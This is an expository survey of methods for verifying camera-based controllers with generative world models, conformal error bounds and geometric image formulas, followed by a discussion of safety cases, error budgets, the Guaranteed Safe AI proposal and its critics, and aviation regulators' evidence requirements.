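### Whether the generator should have latent inputs

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that latent inputs harm verification. Latent inputs make a GAN's images more varied, but nobody knows what a latent value of 0.3 stands for, so there is no sensible way to choose the range of latent values. A wide range makes the verifier consider many images that the camera would never deliver. Their own generator has no latent inputs and produces one image for each state.

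Experiments on a braking task and three simple control games compared a GAN with a generator that has no latent inputs. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on how well the system meets its requirement, and the interval between the bounds was 1.9 to 69 times narrower without latent inputs. The factor of 69 comes from a game in which the controller balances a pole on a cart. The picture in that game depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, so any variation that latent inputs add is an error. On the braking task, the interval was about 3.8 times narrower. Runs with the generator that has no latent inputs also stayed closer to runs with the camera, but the improvement on the braking task was small, with an average deviation of 4.5% of the range of possible states, compared with 5.3% for the GAN.

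Akinwande and colleagues object that a single image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. Suppose a controller brakes at 90% in daylight but only at 30% at dusk, because it misjudges the distance in dim light. If both conditions are equally common, a generator that produces only one image per distance might produce one that makes f brake at 60%. With the benchmark's braking strengths, a car that starts 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second then stops after about 35 metres, so the proof succeeds even though the same car needs 48 metres to stop at dusk.

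They therefore keep a few latent inputs but give each a physical meaning. In the colour braking model, the only one is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. An engineer can then understand the range of conditions the proof covers, and can test the generator by comparing its image with a frame taken at the same sun altitude. The verifier lets the sun jump to any altitude between frames, which again makes the proof harder but still covers every way the altitude could change.

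The sun's altitude can only rescale and shift whole channels of the image and of the network's last layer of features, which keeps verification manageable. This restriction ties the scene's geometry to the state, but probably also limits how well the model can render shadows that lengthen as the sun sinks.

Physical latent inputs cover only the conditions that someone chose to vary in the training data. The colour model, for example, has no input for rain or a dirty lens. A GAN's latent inputs could in principle capture variation in the data that nobody named, but it would be unclear which part of Z contains it.

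Images loosen the bounds even without latent inputs. Geng and colleagues attribute an average of 67% to 78% of the excess width in their bounds to the generator and f, and the rest to the equations of motion. They tighten the bounds by dividing the set of starting states along the dimension that most affects f's actions. This reduced the unresolved share from 22% to 8% in the pole-balancing game, but in a four-dimensional version of the braking task, 56% was still unresolved at the time limit.

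### Matching the controller's actions

An image affects the rest of the loop only through f's action, so Geng and colleagues use that action in their generator's training loss. One term is the pixel error, with more weight on the parts of the image that change f's action when hidden. The other is λ times the squared difference between f's actions on the real and the generated image.

The second term can matter greatly. In a game where f drives an underpowered car up a hill, a generator trained without this term had the lowest pixel error of the three compared. Runs with this generator still deviated from runs with the camera by 3.05%, nearly as much as the GAN's 3.52%. Adding the second term reduced the deviation to 0.07%. A low pixel error is therefore weak evidence that a control loop will behave the same way with generated images.

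However, the generator can fit f while producing less accurate images. When Geng and colleagues raised λ to 100, the pixel error rose to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its value without the second term, while f's actions and the resulting runs stayed about as accurate as before. They conclude that the generator then fits the controller rather than the camera, and they use λ = 0.1.

This matters most for states missing from the training data. Suppose a bridge casts a shadow on the road and f misjudges the distance only when the car is between 20 and 21 metres from the obstacle, a range the training frames skip. A generator that has learned how the shadow moves through the picture might draw it correctly at 20.5 metres, and the verifier could then find the error. A generator that has mainly learned which actions f takes at 19 and 22 metres will probably produce an image on which f takes an action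 between those two. At states in the training data, agreement between the actions is good evidence, but developers could get the same evidence by running f on the real frames.

A generator fitted to f also has to be retrained, or at least retested, whenever f changes. Akinwande and colleagues never tuned their world model to the controller, so they could use the same colour model with three different distance estimators. People can also inspect that model's images when a proof fails. With a large λ, an odd-looking counterexample might still trigger the same action as the real image would, so its appearance would do little to show whether the failure is real.

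### Bounding perception errors from recorded runs

One can also leave out the generator and describe only the errors of the perception network. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, do this because they consider it an open question whether generative models are valid stand-ins for the real environment. In their approach, the network's estimate at time k is

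y_k = g(x_k) + v_k,

where x_k is the true state, g(x_k) is the quantity that the network should report, such as the position, and v_k is its error. If the verifier knows a limit on v_k, it can compute all reachable states without ever handling an image.

Conformal prediction computes the limit from recorded runs. It takes the largest error from each of N runs and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed failure probability α, the limit is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 1,500 runs and α = 1%, this is the 1,486th error. The error in a new run from the same source then stays within the limit throughout the run with probability at least 99%.

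Perception errors are often much larger in some states than in others, for example where a racing car enters a corner. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions and compute a separate error limit for each, choosing the borders so that the reachable sets stay small. If the failure probabilities of all regions add up to 5%, a new run has at least a 95% probability of staying within every limit, and therefore inside the reachable states that the verifier computes from these limits.

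They tested this with the hill-climbing car, using deliberately blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than the best result from an existing method that sets the limits by time instead of by state. Of 2,000 further runs, 95.2% stayed within the limits. In their second test, a model racing car used a laser scanner to drive around a corner. They verified that the car stays at least 20 centimetres from the walls, again with 95% confidence.

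This approach has a much more direct link to the real sensor than a generator does. If the recorded runs come from a real camera, the guarantee does not depend on generated images resembling real ones. It does assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, with the same controller and the same mix of starting states. The blurred test satisfies this assumption because the limits were computed from blurred runs. If fog first appears after deployment, the guarantee would not cover it, much as a generator-based guarantee would not cover fog if the generator could not produce foggy images. The developer also needs the true state in every recorded frame to compute the errors.

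A 95% guarantee is weak for a safety-critical system, since it allows one run in 20 to leave the proven region. A higher confidence level requires more data, because the method gives a finite limit only if N + 1 is at least 1/α. A guarantee for 99.999% of runs therefore requires at least 99,999 recorded runs, or more if several regions share the failure probability.

Counting crashes can give a stronger figure. If none of 2,000 recorded runs ended in a crash, the usual 3/n rule puts the crash rate at no more than 0.15% with 95% confidence. The reachability analysis adds a proven safety margin, such as the distance from the wall. It also covers combinations of errors that stay within the limits but never occurred in the recorded runs.

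### Writing the camera down as geometry

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid learned image models for a different reason. They point out that a learned model's accuracy is hard to know, so reachable sets based on such a model may not contain every state the real system can reach. They use an explicit formula for the image instead.

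The method treats a scene as a stack of cut-outs on a background. In one game, the controller f controls a pendulum made of two connected arms. The cut-out of the upper arm rotates with the upper joint, and the cut-out of the lower arm rotates with its own angle and moves with the end of the upper arm. For a range of joint angles, the verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on every pixel of each cut-out, as linear functions of the rotation and shift. It then combines the layers and passes the bounds to f.

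These bounds are guaranteed to contain every image the formula can produce. If the real camera follows the formula, coverage holds with ε = 0 and doesn't need to be measured on held-out frames. The method worked on three games with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Computing the image bounds took up to 26 seconds per time step at that size, and the reachable sets grew looser with every step.

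Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the scene must be separable into objects and that real-world use would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality. In the pendulum game, the simulator draws practically the same image as a rotated cut-out. On a road, the formula fails as soon as the lorry ahead turns and shows its side, because rotating, shifting or scaling its rear view cannot produce that image.

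## What a safety argument may claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It starts from one overall claim, breaks it into premises and gives evidence for each. It should also list defeaters, which are findings that would make a premise false. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that high confidence in a system requires a "positive safety case" with quantifiable guarantees, because people who search for faults may fail to find them.

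### Writing the certificate into a safety case

Suppose a car has a camera and a classifier f that reads speed-limit signs. A generator produces images of signs at various distances and sun altitudes, and each speed limit has its own certified region. The developer wants to claim that, in daylight on public roads, the system reports a wrong limit for at most 0.25% of signs. The table shows what this claim depends on.

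| Premise | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate: f reads every generated sign correctly | a verifier's proof | a bug in the verifier |
| Stability: f keeps its answer within ε of every generated image | a second proof, with pixel noise | a sensitivity limit L that the developer only estimated from samples |
| Coverage: nearly every real image lies within ε of a generated one | searches on fresh images | stickers on signs, a wet lens |
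| Labels: nearly every real image close to the region for "50" shows a 50 | people who read a sample of images | a 60 that lies within ε of a generated 50 |
| Scope: the fresh images come from the conditions of use | records of where and when the camera took them | a new camera, a new country |
| Identity: the car runs the networks in the proof | a comparison of the installed files | an update to f after the proof |

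The last premise is easy to forget. Someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) lists this among the open problems of a British research programme on verified AI.

The wording of the overall claim matters as much as the premises. A developer might summarise the colour braking proof of Akinwande and colleagues as "the braking system is robust to changes in lighting". What the proof supports is longer:

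> The car stops short of the obstacle from every starting state in 4,677 of the 10,000 cells if three conditions hold: the car obeys the benchmark's equations of motion, the convolutional network estimates the distance, and every image is one the world model generates for the car's current state and some sun altitude between 0 and 90 degrees.

The short version leaves out the starting states, the choice of network and the generator. It also generalizes from one quantity, the sun's altitude, to all lighting, including tunnels and the glare of oncoming headlights. The equations of motion allow no disturbance, so the proof also doesn't cover a car with worn brakes.

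The long version includes a condition that an engineer can check, whereas the grey braking proof supports no statement about lighting because its latent inputs have no physical meaning.

### An error budget

An error budget adds up all the ways the system can give a wrong answer. In this example, with invented numbers, the developer collects 100,000 fresh, unlabeled images of signs and runs the fast search that the car will use to find a generated match within ε. The search fails on 2,000 images. A slower search finds a match for 1,500 of these, which leaves 500 possible coverage misses. People then read 3,000 random images that have a match, and in every case they see the speed limit whose region the match came from.

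Without a reconstruction gate, f answers on every image, so we must count every coverage miss as an error in the budget. With a gate, the system abstains when the fast search fails and uses the speed limit stored in the car's map. Suppose the map is wrong for at most 5% of the signs on which the system abstains.

| Event | 95% upper limit | Wrong answers without a gate | Wrong answers with a gate |
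|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage miss | 0.54% | 0.54% | included in abstentions |
| Label disagreement | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Abstention | 2.07% | none | 0.10% |
| Total | | 0.64% | 0.20% |

So the system meets its target of 0.25% only with the gate. The developer has to measure the map's 5% error rate on signs that the gate rejects, because the map's errors may be concentrated there. A temporary sign at roadworks, for example, could be both unfamiliar to the generator and missing from the map. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so a total that depends on two limits holds with at least 90% confidence. If the map's error rate is also an estimate, the gated total depends on three limits and holds with at least 85% confidence.

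The two proofs add nothing to either total, so better proofs of the same properties can't lower them. Each total is at least as large as the limit from its weakest statistical premise. If people had read only 300 images, the limit on label disagreements would be 1%, and the gated total would rise to 1.1% however strong the certificate. To claim at most one wrong answer in 100,000, the developer would need people to read at least 300,000 images with no disagreements, even before counting abstentions.

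People also disagree about what an image shows, which makes a small budget hard to audit. Couteau and colleagues analyse the case where a company and its auditor use different evaluators whose scores differ by κ on average. If the auditor wants to catch claims that are off by a margin g, the effective margin is only g − 2κ. If the company's and the auditor's readers differ on 0.2% of the signs, the auditor can't catch errors of 0.4 percentage points or less, which is twice the whole gated budget. The auditor can catch errors of 0.5 points, but by the paper's formulas both sides then need roughly 25 times as many evaluations as they would with perfect agreement.

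### Why not just test the classifier?

The 3,000 images that people read were in effect a test of f. On an image with a match, the certificate and stability determine f's answer, so a label disagreement is an image that f gets wrong. The developer could have asked people to read 3,000 random images instead. That test would have needed no generator, proof or gate, and if f had been right on every image, the 3/n rule would have bounded its error rate on all signs at 0.1%, which is lower than either total in the budget.

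This objection is correct for estimating how often one finished classifier errs under unchanged conditions, and a certificate is a waste of effort for that purpose. Each of the three replies depends on asking a different question.

A validated generator can serve many classifiers. Validation limits the size of a fixed set of real images, those that have no close match or whose match has the wrong label. Any classifier that passes both proofs can err only on images in this set, so the limit applies to all such classifiers at once, even one trained on the validation images. A direct test gives no such protection, because a developer who keeps adjusting a classifier until it passes may only have fitted it to the test.

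The objector can answer that a test set is reusable too, if the developer fixes the list of classifiers before looking at any results. With 1,000 classifiers, an error limit that holds for all those with no test errors is about 9.9/n, not much worse than the 3/n for a single classifier. The reply to the objector therefore works best when a developer repeatedly updates f in response to results. It fails if each update also needs a new generator, a smaller Z or a different ε, because the validation then has to start over.

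Another reply is that the certificate holds for any weighting of the latent region. Suppose 1% of the test images show dusk, and f misreads 5% of signs at dusk and none at other times. A test with 3,000 images contains about 30 from dusk, and f has a 21% chance of reading all of them correctly. If dusk then makes up 30% of driving in winter, the error rate rises to 1.5%, fifteen times the 0.1% limit from the test. A certificate for all sun altitudes does not depend on how common dusk is.

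The evidence for coverage does depend on sampling, though. Thirty dusk images without a miss show only that the miss rate at dusk is probably below about 10%. The developer could collect 3,000 dusk images to tighten this bound, but could then also test f on them directly. The reply holds when there is a reason other than sampling to trust the generator between the tested conditions. A sign's appearance changes smoothly as the sun sinks, so good matches at 10 and 12 degrees are decent evidence for 11 degrees. Correct answers from f at 10 and 12 degrees are much weaker evidence, because a network can fail in a narrow range for no visible reason. The proof rules out such a failure on the generated images.

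The third reply concerns long runs and worst cases. For bounding an average crash rate, testing is again the better method. A braking run can last 238 frames, so bounding the share of runs with an uncovered frame at 0.1% takes about 714,000 independent frames without a miss. Recording 3,000 complete runs without a crash gives the same bound on the crash rate. Those runs contain at most 714,000 frames, and frames within a run need not be independent.

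The certificate does better than testing at showing which starting states are safe. The grey braking proof covers 6,536 cells. Getting a 0.1% limit for each cell by testing would take 3,000 runs per cell, or almost 20 million in total, many of them at high speed towards an obstacle. Images for checking the generator can come from a parked or slow-moving car, and the developer can reuse them for the next controller.

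A claim about every possible run requires the generator to cover every image the camera could see, and no sample can establish that it does. The proof supports such a claim only if something else limits what the camera can see, such as an exact formula for the image or a closed hall with fixed lamps. A failed proof can be useful even without full coverage, because its counterexample is a situation to try on a test track. If the car crashes there, the failure is real regardless of the generator's quality. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in a world model also occurred in a real system.

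### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same pattern to AI systems in general. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. They grade world models and verifiers by how much safety each would give if it worked.

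World models range from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, the assumptions are only implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3, human experts fully audit a model of causes and effects, and at level 4 there is a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. At level 5, the specification has to hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and level 9 covers sound bounds on the probability of failure, including outright proofs.

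By these definitions, a deterministic latent-space certificate combines a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow different levels within one system, so the braking benchmark's equations of motion could rank higher than its camera model, but the camera model is the part in doubt.

They also give a simple formula for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a property proved for T steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − q)^T. This bound is only as reliable as the value used for q, which has to be established outside the proof.

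To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they give several answers:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty. For human behaviour, it can list a set of possible actions and require safety for all of them, much as a latent region requires the right answer for every z.
- An AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
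- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The last answer is the most relevant to generators, and it is correct but incomplete. Direct testing also assumes that future inputs resemble past ones. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car completes a million test miles, but other drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. However, stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and most people who saw the images would not assume that the generator covers the camera's images.

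### Critics and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about "rough approximations" of a system's behaviour over short periods. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, would not make the rover fail. The tool did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites one analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so about 80% would remain even with perfect software.

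Dickson also argues that good data about the starting conditions are often harder to get than the model itself, and that checking whether a physical machine matches its proof would take continuous inspections. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless, as some have proposed, would take far more knowledge of biology than anyone has.

A commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. They ask, for example, for DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating the human body. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but concluded that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. Another commenter objected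 that although a programmer can prove that software does what it should, proving that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's server would require a description of every such fault.

Young claims more generally, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. One result is that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so probably no efficient method solves every case. Some methods can still solve many particular cases, as neural network verifiers do.

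The two sides disagree less about latent-space certificates than they seem to. Both accept that a proof is relative to a model, and the open question is whether anyone can show that a particular model is accurate enough. Nobody has come close to showing this for a camera on a road, since the best braking generator is off by about 30 brightness steps. Omohundro's advice seems more promising for a camera in a factory, where engineers can choose the lamps, the background and the objects that pass in front of it. They would be changing the real inputs to suit the generator, which is often easier than changing the generator to suit the inputs.

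### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Proofs are becoming easier to produce at a faster rate than validated models are. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the British funding agency's programme cancelled a plan to build specialised AI for this kind of work because general models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. The programme moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification, and made cybersecurity its first application.

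That choice avoids much of the problem with generators, because a program's code is already a formal object and needs no learned model to represent it. Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also calls for tools that help people audit assumptions, and monitors that check whether incoming observations fit the model, as a reconstruction gate does for single images.

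Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that language models could write world models as readable programs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested a similar idea by having language models turn descriptions of situations into formal models. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The language models tended to add structure the situation did not support, such as an extra level of bidding. Exact agreement is a strict standard, since two different models can behave identically, and a more lenient comparison is planned. The paper still warns that a correct planner cannot make up for an error in the world model, and the same applies to a correct verifier.

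*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use, because small errors can spread through planning and control and lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that an agent learns and verifies together, and points to earlier work in which the simplified model's error can be measured. Such an error could supply q in the formula above, but only for the conditions in which it was measured.

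### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has the most developed guidance on this kind of evidence. In November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to the rules of each branch of aviation.

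EASA's guidance requires developers to define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the learned component has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain also guides data selection and collection, and calls it a key part of the developer's argument. A developer who uses a latent-space certificate would have to connect the latent region to this domain, which serves as the set of real inputs in scope.

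In a 2026 paper on aviation oversight, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared domain. This includes robustness tests, monitoring in service, and controls on how developers collect, select and label data and on whether the data are representative. An EASA research project on approving machine learning likewise treated data representativeness, generalisation and robustness as three separate topics. A certificate is evidence about robustness. It can't replace evidence that the data are representative, because the searches for generated matches would themselves need representative data.

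NASA (2024) similarly set out to identify "relevant and necessary evidence" for learned components in aircraft. Necessary evidence may not be sufficient. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* says that several areas need more research before there are practicable ways to comply.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can help to assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several certification objectives. The partners demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing for ground maintenance. They used statistical techniques alongside formal proofs, including for checks on data quality. Collins Aerospace (2023) describes robustness as the response to inputs near the edge of the operational domain, which is broader than resistance to faint pixel noise. The study also concluded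 that formal methods need further research before they can handle larger, high-dimensional models, which include networks that read camera images.
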